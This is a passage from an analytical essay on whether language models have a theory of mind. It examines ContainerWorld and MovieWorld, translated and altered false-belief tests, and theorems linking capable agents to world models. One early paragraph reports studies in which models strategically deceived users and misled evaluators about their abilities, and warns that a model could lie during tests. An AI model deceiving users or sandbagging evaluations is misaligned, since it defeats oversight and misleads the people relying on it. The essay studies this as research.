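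The weaker models can state what a character perceives, but their dialogue does not reflect it. This doesn't show that they have a theory of mind and fail to apply it, because stating what a character perceives is only one ingredient of a theory of mind. Writing a lively line for a game is also a different task from predicting what someone will say. Still, if a model can fail to use its knowledge of who heard what when the format changes, then finding that knowledge in one setting is weak grounds for relying on it in another.

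Finally, a model might reach a sound judgement and report something else. Hieu Minh Nguyen's survey in *ToM4AI 2025* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which language models strategically deceived users under pressure or misled evaluators about their abilities. Nguyen warns that a model could lie about its own theory-of-mind abilities during a test. A more ordinary risk is that a model tells users what they want to hear about a quarrel. A better theory of mind does not reduce either risk. Nguyen notes that it would make deception more sophisticated and better targeted, so a model's dishonesty could become harder to spot as its judgements become more accurate.

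### How the conditions add up

Suppose a judgement is reliable only if five conditions hold. The model has a theory of mind that covers the case, the theory is right about people like this one, the model has the facts that matter, it applies the theory to those facts, and it reports the result honestly. If each condition holds 95% of the time, independently of the others, then all five hold with a probability of

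0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

Nobody has measured these rates for any model, so the figures only illustrate how much it would help to show that a model has a suitable theory of mind. If we became certain that it does, and the other four conditions stayed at 95%, the result would rise from 77% to only about 81%. If we had initially put the chance that it has one at 50%, the same discovery would double the result, from about 41% to 81%.

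The 77% figure also rests on the strong assumption that the conditions fail independently. All five could hold as often as 95% of the time if they tend to fail together, for instance because the theory is wrong about strange situations and the model also lacks facts about them, or 75% of the time if they never fail together. But joint failures would be concentrated in the unfamiliar situations where the trust argument was supposed to help, so a higher average might not justify much more trust there. A model may also reach the right answer by luck or by another route when a condition fails, so 77% is not a forecast of its accuracy.

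### Generalising without a theory

The argument is that a theory of mind would support good judgements in new situations, not that it is the only thing that could. Muchovej and colleagues found that GPT-4o lacked an abstract and consistent theory of mind, but they accept that future models might become steadily more proficient in social situations without ever acquiring one. If so, a user might have good reason to trust a model without a theory of mind.

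The classic example of competence without the usual internal processes is an imaginary computer that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981. Its programmers store every sensible conversation that could fit into, say, an hour of typing. Each time a person types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches everything typed so far and replies with the next line of that conversation. It could discuss the silent friend as sensibly as anyone. Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because all the intelligence it displayed belonged to its programmers.

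No one could build Block's machine, because even if only ten words could sensibly follow at each point, there would be 10^100 conversations of 100 words, and the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. His point was that the machine is logically possible, so sensible behaviour, however extensive, doesn't guarantee that intelligent processes produced it.

The lookup-table machine would deserve a good deal of trust during the hour its table covers. But a user could know this only by knowing how the programmers had filled in the table, because one correct entry is no evidence that the next is correct. A real language model is far too small to store a reply for every possible conversation, so it must rely on regularities that many conversations share. Those regularities might amount to a theory of mind, or to many narrower patterns about parties, apologies and unanswered messages.

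### Theorems about capable agents

Two theorems seem to support the opposite conclusion from Block's. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that copes with a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves something similar for an agent that can pursue a wide enough range of goals. If predicting people is like acting in these environments, then a system that makes good social judgements everywhere would need a causal model of minds.

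Richens and Everitt measure an agent by its regret, which is how far its expected success falls short of the best possible. They then intervene on variables in the environment and tell the agent what has changed. In the proof, they mix interventions in different proportions and find the proportion at which the agent's best decision changes.

Suppose the colleague who prefers the near café goes to the far one with probability 0.1 if she thinks both are open, and with certainty if she thinks the near one is closed. Someone then convinces her, with probability q, that the near café is closed, and otherwise that it is open. She now goes to the far café with probability q + 0.1(1 − q), which passes one half when q is about 0.44. A predictor that always picks the likelier café will switch its prediction at that point. If her chance of going to the far café when she thinks both are open were 0.3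 instead, the predictor would switch at about 0.29. Anyone who can observe where the predictor switches can therefore work out the probability that its predictions depend on. Richens and Everitt show that, for almost all environments that meet their assumptions, enough switching points reveal the whole causal structure behind the agent's success, including relations between hidden variables. If the agent's decisions are somewhat worse than the best possible, the switching points reveal an approximate model that may leave out weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after changes like the one to the colleague's belief. This formally supports the claim that a correct causal model works in new cases.

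The theorem by Richens and colleagues concerns goals rather than changes in the environment. Suppose pressing a button brings a lift 70% of the time. An agent must choose between two goals: that the lift comes at most k times in 100 presses, or that it comes more than k times. A competent agent will choose "more" when k is 50 and "at most" when k is 90. It will switch near 70, so we can estimate the probability from its choices.

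In general, let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. Suppose the agent can handle goals with up to n steps and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. The estimate of P that its choices reveal is then off by at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If an outcome has an even chance of happening and the agent does at least 90% as well as the best possible agent, the error bound is about 0.24 for goals of up to 11 steps and about 0.07 for goals of up to 101. An agent that does this well on longer goals must have learned a more accurate model. In experiments with a small random environment of 20 states, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

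| | Richens and Everitt | Richens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | The environment | The goal |
| What the agent must have learned | The causal structure behind its success | How likely each action is to lead to each next state |
| What the agent must be able to do | Decide well after changes to any variable in the environment | Achieve goals that take several steps |
| Main assumptions about the setting | The agent's decision does not alter the environment, and the agent knows what has changed | A finite number of states, all reachable from one another, fixed rules, and nothing hidden from the agent |

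These theorems concern the information in an agent's choices, not how the agent produces them, so they do not contradict Block. A lookup table that listed a good action for every goal would meet the conditions of the theorem by Richens and colleagues, and an outsider could extract a world model from it by the same method. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the agent's behaviour encodes the model, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. The theorems also do not establish that an agent's knowledge takes the unified form that Muchovej and colleagues require of a theory of mind.

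### Why the theorems do not settle the case of minds

Richens and Everitt's theorem is closer to the case of minds because it allows hidden variables, and other people's beliefs are hidden. The theorem assumes that decisions do not affect the environment. This fits a system that only predicts what the friend will do, but it fits less well once the chatbot advises the user to apologise, because the advice may change the friend's behaviour. Richens and Everitt expect their result to extend to such cases.

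The larger obstacle is that the agent must predict nearly as well as possible after any change to what the friend believes, wants or feels, and after any random mixture of such changes. There are infinitely many mixtures, so no test could confirm this directly. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have learned some causal knowledge, though less than a full model. They also point out that an agent can't learn a causal model if its training data are insufficient to identify that model. Muchovej and colleagues expect other language models to do about as badly as GPT-4o, for the related reason that such models struggle to recover causal models from statistical regularities.

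The theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes that the agent can observe everything in its environment, and they leave open what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables. They also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the next step need not have learned a world model, because it can choose the best action without knowing how likely each outcome is. A chatbot that answers a single question about what someone will do next may be closer to this case than to an agent carrying out a long plan.

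Two papers from 2026 extend the result to partly hidden environments. One of them, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), shows that the result still holds if the goals refer to the hidden states. An agent may then achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, it can act as well as possible without knowing the hidden world. Language models learn much of what they know about people by predicting text, which is observable, and not by being right about the writer's actual state of mind.

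*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that an agent that performs well on average in a partly hidden environment must be able to predict observations, but only in the ways its tasks require. When different hidden causes produce the same observable behaviour, good performance doesn't show which of them the agent has modelled. But if two histories look alike at the end and call for opposite confident predictions, the agent must remember the difference between them.

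For example, two versions of the Sally-Anne story can both end with the marble in the box, but with Sally watching Anne move it in only one. A system that remembers only where the marble is will treat the two versions alike and get one wrong. To do well on both, it must keep some record that distinguishes them. That record might amount to "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" or to "Sally was out of the room when the marble moved". The theorem gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Povinelli and Vonk raised this objection about chimpanzees.

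Nayebi identifies two more gaps that matter for social judgement. First, an agent can make the best yes-or-no bet every time without its bets revealing whether it puts the probability at 55% or 95%, so a chatbot that always names the most likely explanation might be no guide to how likely that explanation is. Second, complete knowledge of what each action tends to lead to does not, in general, determine what would have happened if someone had acted differently. People who ask why a friend has gone quiet usually want to know this, for example whether she would have stopped writing if nobody had made a particular remark.

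*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the term "world model" as ambiguous and notes that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. A system could therefore model rooms, containers and movements well but people poorly.

Even if someone proved a version of these theorems for minds, it would be of limited use to a person deciding whether to trust a chatbot. The theorems show that an agent has learned a model if it performs well across a very wide range of conditions. Anyone who already knew that a chatbot judged people well across such a range wouldn't need the model as a reason to trust it.

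## Testing whether a model's judgements are coherent, abstract and consistent

Muchovej and colleagues tested GPT-4o for three properties they think any theory of mind must have, even one unlike ours. A coherent theory combines beliefs, desires and costs systematically to predict actions. An abstract theory applies the same principles when a situation's surface details change but its logic stays the same. A theory is consistent if the mental states it infers from actions fit the actions it predicts from mental states, even if both are wrong.

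A separate study tests each property. The coherence study compares GPT-4o's judgements with a model of human judgement. The other two mainly compare GPT-4o's judgements with each other, so a system whose theory of mind was consistent but unlike people's could still pass them.

### Two worlds built to the same plan

ContainerWorld is a very short story about a man called Jason who wants some fruit. He stands in the corner of a room next to a closed box, and a covered basket stands in the opposite corner, about fifty steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each contains. He likes either both fruits or only one. GPT-4o has to predict which container he will open.

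The story is simple enough that Muchovej and colleagues could ask about every possible version. There are nine ways to fill the two containers, nine combinations of beliefs about them and three sets of tastes, which makes 243 versions. GPT-4o had to answer each in a fixed format. They read off the probabilities it assigned to "box" and "basket" as the next token and treated these as its confidence in each prediction.

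MovieWorld replaces the fruit with films. Alex is at a foreign film festival and speaks little of the local language. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each lasts 120 minutes, so he can't see both. Each film is an action film, a romance or a mixture of the two. Waiting corresponds to Jason's walking, and every configuration in one world has a counterpart in the other. The table shows one example.

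| | ContainerWorld | MovieWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Tastes | Jason likes apples and dislikes oranges | Alex likes action films and dislikes romances |
| Beliefs | Oranges in the box, apples in the basket | A romance in 5 minutes, an action film in 90 |
| Facts | Apples in the box, oranges in the basket | An action film in 5 minutes, a romance in 90 |
| Expected action | He walks to the basket | He waits for the later film |

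Both men are mistaken, and both take extra trouble to get something they will dislike. Someone who predicted their actions from the facts, or who assumed that people always save effort, would be wrong about both.

The same configuration also lets an observer infer what someone likes from what he believes and does. Suppose an observer knows what Jason believes but not what he likes, and sees him walk to the basket. If Jason liked oranges, he would have opened the box beside him, so he must like apples and dislike oranges. The same reasoning shows that Alex likes action films and dislikes romances.

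### Coherence in ContainerWorld

Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o's predictions with those of HumanToM, a simple rule-based program that combines beliefs, desires and costs as a rational planner would. They also built versions that leave out one or two of these factors. One version, Cost, uses only effort, so it always predicts the box.

A draft by Muchovej and colleagues reports that GPT-4o agreed with HumanToM in 87% of configurations and with Cost in 74%. None of the other versions did better than Cost. The researchers concluded that GPT-4o follows some core principles of action prediction and may have a coherent theory of mind.

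The 87% is less impressive given how rarely HumanToM predicts the basket. Crossing the room is worthwhile only if Jason thinks the box holds nothing he likes and the basket holds something he does. That is true in 36 of the 243 configurations. HumanToM predicts the box in the other 85%, so a program that always answered "box" would agree with it almost as often as GPT-4o did.

The 36 cases where HumanToM chooses the basket are more informative, and we can work out GPT-4o's results on them from the published percentages. GPT-4o agreed 74% of the time with a program that always chooses the box, so it chose the box 180 times and the basket 63 times. To agree with HumanToM 212 times in all, it must have chosen the basket in 34 of those 36 cases. Getting these right requires taking account of what Jason likes and what he thinks is in both containers, so this is decent evidence of coherence within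 ContainerWorld. However, GPT-4o also chose the basket, which is across the room, in 29 cases where HumanToM chooses the box.

### Abstractness across the two worlds

GPT-4o's agreement with HumanToM fell to 60% in MovieWorld. HumanToM was still the best match, but the runner-up was now a version that ignores beliefs, at 49%. Muchovej and colleagues think the drop probably comes from changing the kind of cost from effort to time. They see the drop as further evidence that these abilities are fragile.

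The same arithmetic shows where the disagreements lie.

| | Agreement where HumanToM picks the near box or early film (207 cases) | Agreement where HumanToM picks the far basket or late film (36 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContainerWorld | 178 | 34 | 212 |
| MovieWorld | 110 | 36 | 146 |

GPT-4o predicted that Alex would wait in every case where his beliefs gave him good reason to. In all 97 disagreements, HumanToM predicted that he would go to the early film and GPT-4o did not. GPT-4o's main problem in MovieWorld is therefore a strong bias towards the later film. It showed a similar but weaker bias towards the basket.

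Agreement with HumanToM doesn't show whether GPT-4o has an abstract theory of its own, so Muchovej and colleagues correlated its answers to matching questions in the two worlds. They tested predicted actions and three kinds of mental-state inference: what the character believes given his tastes and action, what he likes given his beliefs and action, and both at once given only the action. Every question also gave GPT-4o the true contents of the containers or the true genres of the films. A correlation of 1 would mean that its answers in the two worlds rose and fell together perfectly, as HumanToM's do.

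| What GPT-4o had to judge | Question settings per world | Correlation between worlds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 243 | .48 | .41 to .56 |
| Beliefs | 54 | .78 | .68 to .85 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 18 | .39 | .20 to .57 |
| Desires | 162 | .18 | .09 to .27 |

Only the belief inferences carried over well. Muchovej and colleagues acknowledge that these may rest on "some form of an abstract representation", but conclude that overall GPT-4o has no abstract theory of mind.

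The correlation for actions is hard to interpret because GPT-4o leaned towards the later film. It chose the more demanding option 63 times in ContainerWorld and, if it always named one of the two films, 133 times in MovieWorld. Two sets of yes-or-no choices with such different totals can't correlate above about .54. Muchovej and colleagues correlated probabilities, so .54 is not a strict limit here. Still, a correlation of .48 could mean that GPT-4o ordered the cases in much the same way in both worlds but favoured the later film far too strongly. That would be a real error, but a narrower one than having no common principles. The correlation of .18 for desires is harder to explain in this way.

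### Are the two worlds really equivalent?

The test of abstractness assumes that replacing a walk with a wait changes only the surface of the problem. In theory this is true, because a planner needs to know only how burdensome each option is, and a theory of mind that could handle effort but not time would be a poor one. Muchovej and colleagues made this change to prevent models from succeeding by relying on superficial features.

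The difference in size between the two inconveniences doesn't explain GPT-4o's choices. Fifty steps take less than a minute, while the later film means another 85 minutes of waiting. If that difference mattered, GPT-4o should have chosen the early film more often than it chose the box, but it did the opposite. It may have treated five minutes as too little time to get to a screening, though nothing in the story suggests this.

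The mixed options are a better reason to doubt that the worlds are equivalent. A box of apples and oranges is as good as a box of apples to someone who wants one apple, but an action-romance is worse than an action film for someone who dislikes romances, because he has to sit through the romance. Someone who likes both genres might also wait for a film that combines them. Alex therefore has some reason to wait in 36 of the cases where HumanToM predicts he will go to the early film. That leaves at least 61 disagreements in which nothing he believes or likes favours waiting.

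The wording of the questions may explain some of these results. *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier draft of the study, includes the prompts. The ContainerWorld question is which container the man "would" take fruit from, whereas the MovieWorld question is which screening Alex "should" go to. "Should" can be a request for advice, and good advice depends on what is really showing, which the prompt also states. This would help explain why a version of HumanToM without beliefs came second in MovieWorld. The final wording may differ, but both drafts report the same results for one of the MovieWorld tests, so the question and answers probably stayed the same.

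A model with a theory of mind should be able to handle a changed verb, as long as the new verb doesn't change the question. In MovieWorld it arguably does, so the drop there is weaker evidence against abstractness than it first appears.

### Two checks of consistency

Even if GPT-4o has only narrow theories that don't fit one another, its judgements should still fit together within each world. Muchovej and colleagues tested this in two ways.

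Suppose Jason believes that the box holds oranges and the basket holds apples, and he opens the box. GPT-4o has to say which fruit he likes. The more lenient check puts this answer into a new configuration and tests whether GPT-4o then predicts that Jason will open the box. The answers "he likes both fruits" and "he likes only oranges" should pass, but "he likes only apples" should fail, because Jason would then have opened the basket.

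The stricter check uses Bayes' rule to calculate how confident GPT-4o should be in each answer, given its own action predictions. For example, it might predict that Jason will open the box with a probability of 0.9 if he likes both fruits, 0.9 if he likes only oranges and 0.2 if he likes only apples. If the three preferences were equally likely beforehand, their probabilities after he opens the box should be 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. Muchovej and colleagues compared figures like these with the probabilities GPT-4o gave when asked directly about the mental state. A model that was 90% sure he likes only oranges would pass the lenient check but do badly on this one.

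GPT-4o fell short on both. The table takes its percentages from the draft and its correlations from an earlier version of the study, published in the 2025 workshop volume edited by Alon and colleagues.

| Inference | Lenient check, ContainerWorld | Lenient check, MovieWorld | Bayesian check, MovieWorld (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 78% | 81% | .03 |
| Desires | 58% | 83% | .57 |
| Both together | 56% | 89% | .13 |

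In ContainerWorld the Bayesian check found no positive correlation for any of the three.

A mental state picked at random would pass the lenient check about half the time, because each question comes once with each of the two actions and any mental state leads GPT-4o to predict one or the other. It would pass somewhat more often if the analysis left out actions that no mental state could explain. The ContainerWorld results for desires and for joint inferences are close to this chance rate, while the MovieWorld results are well above it. The workshop version calls the MovieWorld figures "striking agreement", but the later paper counts the same sort of result as a failure because it doesn't reach 100%.

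The poor lenient scores in ContainerWorld seem to be the study's best evidence of inconsistency. GPT-4o often explained Jason's action by tastes that, according to its own predictions, would have led him to do the opposite. This evidence doesn't depend on what people would say or on whether the two worlds match.

A user can run a rough version of this check. Suppose a chatbot explains that the silent friend feels hurt and is waiting for an apology. The user could open a new conversation, describe someone who feels hurt and is waiting for an apology, and ask whether she is likely to write first. If the answer is yes, the chatbot's explanation doesn't account for the friend's silence. An answer of no would show only that the two answers agree, since both could be wrong about the friend.

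### Why the Bayesian check may be too strict

The Bayesian check depends on the prior probability of each mental state, but Muchovej and colleagues don't report asking GPT-4o for its priors. This omission matters most for beliefs, because people are usually right about what is in a box, and the prompts state its contents. It would be reasonable for a model to treat Jason's belief as true unless his behaviour suggested otherwise, but that model would score badly on the check if the calculation treated true and false beliefs as equally likely.

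That expectation could also explain why GPT-4o's belief inferences agreed best between the two worlds, at .78, yet had almost no relation to its own action predictions in MovieWorld, at .03. If GPT-4o tended to answer that people believe what is true, it would do so for both fruit and films, whatever the character did. In that case, the one encouraging result on abstractness isn't evidence of a theory of mind either.

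Some questions also have no good answer. If Jason likes both fruits and crosses the room anyway, no belief would explain it, at least under HumanToM's rules. About a sixth of the belief questions and more than a quarter of the desire questions are like this. For these, the Bayesian calculation compares probabilities that are very low for a coherent predictor, so small irregularities in them can change the result a lot.

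Developers who only want consistent answers can have a separate program make the inferences. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) have a language model propose possible mental states and estimate how likely each would make the observed action. A separate program then applies Bayes' rule, so the inferences follow from the action predictions by construction. This method did better than language models alone or with step-by-step prompting, even with a small language model that usually does poorly on theory-of-mind tasks. This suggests that a model may contain more information about how mental states lead to actions than its direct explanations reveal. Any theory of mind in such a system would belong partly to the program around the model.

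### What a fair standard would be

Muchovej and colleagues expected correlations at or near the maximum in both the abstractness and the consistency studies. That expectation is right for a noiseless rule-based program such as HumanToM, but it may be wrong for anything else with a theory of mind, including people.

Muchovej and colleagues report no human answers to these questions. HumanToM comes from a well-supported line of research on how people judge actions, but it isn't a sample of people. Some adults would surely say Alex would wait for a film he would enjoy more, and others would say he would skip the festival. Adults also depart from rational predictions on simpler tasks, as they did in the violin experiment. Without human figures for both worlds, we can't say how far .48 is below what people would achieve. They also don't report how well GPT-4o's answers agree when the same question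 is slightly reworded. If rewording alone brought the correlation down to .7, the .48 between worlds would look less dramatic.

Their confidence measure adds some noise. They note in the draft that it overestimates the probability of words of more than one token, such as "dislikes", which splits into "dis" and "likes". They think this makes little difference because it affects all the tasks. But it affects the desire questions most directly, and those had the lowest correlation between worlds.

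A token's probability may not be a good measure of what a model believes. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a belief as a hidden quantity that any one answer reveals only imperfectly, so they estimate it from a model's answers to many different prompts about the same case. They also point out that people turn vague beliefs into numbers inconsistently, so some inconsistency doesn't show that a belief is missing. By this reasoning, testing each configuration with a single prompt can't distinguish a model with no stable view from one that expresses a stable view inconsistently.

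The most serious limit is the age of the model. In November 2024, Muchovej and colleagues tested one version of GPT-4o, from May 2024. The answer format left no room for written reasoning. De Haan and colleagues found that models trained to reason are more robust on theory-of-mind tasks, so the results may be weak evidence about the models people use in late 2026. Muchovej and colleagues left open whether their findings hold for other models.

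Nobody appears to have published a rerun of ContainerWorld and MovieWorld on a newer model. One obstacle is that the method needs token probabilities, which some companies don't provide, so the draft excludes Claude 3.5, then Anthropic's current model. Reasoning models are also hard to test this way, because their written reasoning has usually settled the answer before they give it, and the final token's probability is close to 1. Testers could instead ask the same question many times and count the answers, or ask the model to state a probability. Smolin and Wilder found that stated probabilities are fairly good measures of belief, especially in the most capable models. A rerun would be cheap, since each world has only 243 short prompts.

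### The same questions in five languages

Translation is another way to change the surface of a story without changing its logic. Sally has the same belief about her marble whether the story is in German or Japanese. In *XToM*, Chan, Yim and colleagues (2025) translated 900 stories and dialogues from three English benchmarks into Chinese, German, French and Japanese. GPT-4o made the first translations, and three native speakers per language corrected them. Chan and colleagues also replaced the English names with labels such as "Person 1".

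The most useful part comes from FANToM, a set of conversations in which some participants miss part of what the others say. In each language, 318 questions are about what somebody believes and 300 are about facts. The fact questions show whether a model understands the language well enough to follow the conversation. The table gives the percentage of belief questions that two of the ten models answered correctly.

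| | English | Chinese | German | French | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 54.1 | 48.4 | 46.9 | 56.9 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o, asked to think step by step | 72.6 | 59.7 | 67.6 | 71.4 | 72.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 75.5 | 84.3 | 83.0 | 82.1 | 82.7 |

GPT-4o answered 88–92% of the fact questions correctly in every language, so poor comprehension doesn't explain its low scores on beliefs. Its belief score also differed by more than 12 points between German and Japanese, a gap too large to be due to chance with this many questions. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, did much better. Its scores in the four translated languages were within about 2 points of one another, and only English was noticeably lower.

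A model can get similar scores in two languages while giving different answers. If it gets 80% right in both French and German, it might miss the same questions each time or completely different ones. Chan and colleagues therefore also checked whether models gave the same answer to the same question across languages. The models usually did for questions about facts but often did not for questions about beliefs. Larger models were more consistent about facts, but not reliably more consistent about beliefs.

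A theory of mind that applied the same principles in every language should not behave like this, so the result counts against abstractness in most of these models, though not conclusively. Belief questions, unlike fact questions, require a model to remember who was present when, and this may be harder in some languages. Translation can also change more than the wording. Models did worse on translations of one conversation about festivals, and Chan and colleagues suspect that the cultural references became harder to follow.

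In the same data, most models did better on second-order questions about beliefs than on first-order ones. In English, GPT-4o got 61% of the second-order questions right and 51% of the first-order ones. This is strange, because someone who can work out what Anne thinks Sally thinks would normally find it at least as easy to work out what Sally thinks. The result suggests that the two kinds of question differ in some way unrelated to how many beliefs are nested, or that models answer some of them without working out what the characters think.

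Contamination probably doesn't explain the FANToM results. When Chan and colleagues prompted GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 to reproduce items from the three benchmarks, neither produced a match from FANToM. Both reproduced patterns or whole items from ToMi, an older set of Sally-Anne stories. GPT-4o did so in 36 of 100 attempts in English but only 9 in French. For stories like these, a difference between languages may reflect what the model has memorised in each.

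### Other ways to keep the logic and change the story

Before the GPT-4o study, Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues had already tried to separate a story's logic from its details in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023). They wrote fixed templates for how a character's perceptions, beliefs and actions depend on one another, and had a language model fill them with many different stories. Researchers can then test whether a model handles the same causal structure in a kitchen and on a ship. This variety is an advantage over relying on a single pair of settings, ContainerWorld and MovieWorld. Sahin and colleagues also found some evidence of abstraction inside a model, Qwen2.5-14B, whose internal activity was similar across tasks with the same structure but very different content.

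The most recent test of this kind examines a model's own beliefs rather than the beliefs it attributes to others. Smolin and Wilder gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment would produce the higher result. They asked 16 questions about each case, some of which posed the same decision in different terms. For example, they might tell a model that it should act if the probability is above one third, that missing a true case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or that acting means taking a bet at equivalent odds.

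Smolin and Wilder inferred one number per case from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put answers in the right order about 80–95% of the time. They stayed accurate for a framing and a setting that had not been used to fit the statistical model. Weaker models' answers were much harder to predict.

GPT-4o seemed to lack this kind of regularity, which increases with capability, so there is some reason to expect a newer model to do better in ContainerWorld and MovieWorld. But a single stable estimate of whether someone is the werewolf is much simpler than a model of how beliefs and desires together produce actions, and a system could form such an estimate without having such a model.

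## Altered versions of familiar tests

ContainerWorld and MovieWorld change a story's surface details but keep its logic. Testers can also keep a well-known story almost word for word and change one detail that should change the answer. A model that tracks what the characters can see and know should then change its answer, while one that has only learned how such stories usually end may give the usual ending.

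### Ullman's eight stories

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) appeared in the same month that Kosinski announced his first results. Ullman took two stories from tests that GPT-3-davinci-003 had passed and altered each in four ways. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is away. After each alteration, the character has either a true belief or no reason to hold the original false one. Ullman measured how likely the model was to complete a sentence such as "She believes that the bag is full of" with the wrong word.

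| What Ullman changed | Wrong completion | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam that the bag holds popcorn, and she believes her friend | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
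| Both of the cat's containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers and not in them, and John looks around the room | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say that he is going to move the cat | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is where John left it | 99% |

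The last result is the hardest to excuse, because it requires no knowledge of plastic or labels. Mark moved the cat himself.

The model's answers were less stable than these percentages suggest. In one test, the bag was transparent and Sam was delighted to find it. When the model was asked what she loves eating, its answers favoured "popcorn" over "chocolate" by 58% to 36%. An earlier version of Ullman's paper reported the opposite because an extra space in the prompt had reversed the answer.

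Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than they would in an average. A machine that answers 100 questions such as 3 × 7 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261 should not be credited with 99% success at multiplication, because a general method would work for both. This argument is persuasive when the new question requires only the principle being tested. However, long multiplication also requires carrying digits, and a pupil who understands the method may still make a mistake. Ullman's stories are a fairer test than long multiplication because they are hardly longer than the originals, but most of them require some extra knowledge about the world.

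Kosinski's later controls included two similar changes, and GPT-4 usually coped with them. It did far worse when the character could simply see through the container. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, tried Ullman's transparent version on a larger set of Kosinski's stories, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered only 18.8% correctly. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture.)

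### Stories selected because a model fails them

Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, automated the search for difficult stories. In their system, ExploreToM, a language model first generates a setting, with characters, rooms and objects. A program then builds plots from a fixed list of actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone a fact. After every action, it updates its record of what each character knows. It can also add a secret onlooker, or a character who misses something while distracted by a phone. The program uses this record to write the questions and the correct answers, so the answers don't depend on a language model's judgement.

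The program looks for difficult plots with A*, a standard method for finding the path with the lowest total score through a very large set of options. An unfinished story's score includes the share of questions about it that the target model answers correctly, so the search tends to extend stories on which the model is already making mistakes.

Across the 18 types of resulting stories, GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 9% to 77%, and that of Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, ranged from 0% to 75%. Both models did best on stories in which characters chat in private. All the questions were first-order.

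Accuracy on stories selected in this way doesn't show how often a model fails in general. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, makes its mistakes at random, and faces four questions about each story. It will get all four wrong in about one story in 625 (0.2⁴ = 0.0016). A search through several thousand stories would find a few of these, and the model would score 0% on them. But chance is unlikely to fully explain GPT-4o's results. The same kind of search never brought its accuracy below 47% on stories built around casual conversation, but its accuracy was 40% or lower on every type built around moving or changing objects, which points to a real weakness.

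Randomly generated stories give a better estimate of how often models fail, because nobody has selected them for difficulty. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) tests models on stories that are random apart from a few fixed events that create a false belief. GPT-4 and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 both scored 100% on a five-event Sally-Anne story, but on random stories of the same length GPT-4 scored 75% and R1 87%. Some of their success on the original story therefore seems to depend on its familiar form. Twelve students averaged 96% on stories from the same generator.

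### What changed with reasoning models

De Haan and colleagues tested reasoning models almost three years after Ullman's stories became public, so they wrote new stories based on the same alterations. They reported scores for seven of the new stories, with two questions on each. A model earned full credit only if both its answer and its explanation were right, and half credit if it came close or corrected itself when asked why.

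They label the transparent containers 2A and the change from "in" to "on" 2B. This table averages their scores for the other five alterations.

| Model | Other five alterations | 2A | 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with written reasoning | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok-3-mini | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 50% | 0% |
| Claude, without written reasoning | 70% | 0% | 0% |

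Written reasoning helped Claude. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, then writes and reads a label that says "nike shoes". Without written reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes because the label would override his memory. When asked why, it changed its answer.

Item 2A takes place in a room with an aquarium and a transparent plastic bag of water. Adu puts a flower in the bag and goes to school. Lin moves the flower to the aquarium, and Adu comes back into the room. The questions are where he will look for the flower and where he thinks it is. De Haan and colleagues expect the answer "the aquarium", because he can see the flower as soon as he looks that way. In item 2B, Adu leaves the flower on a chest and Lin moves it onto a suitcase, again in plain view.

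De Haan and colleagues think the models failed because these changes are trivial only to someone who can picture the room, while working out the answer from words alone takes several steps. Claude's reasoning summary for 2B suggests another explanation. It lists who moved the flower and who was away, describes the story as "a classic false belief task", and concludes that Adu will look on the chest, but doesn't mention that a flower on a suitcase is visible.

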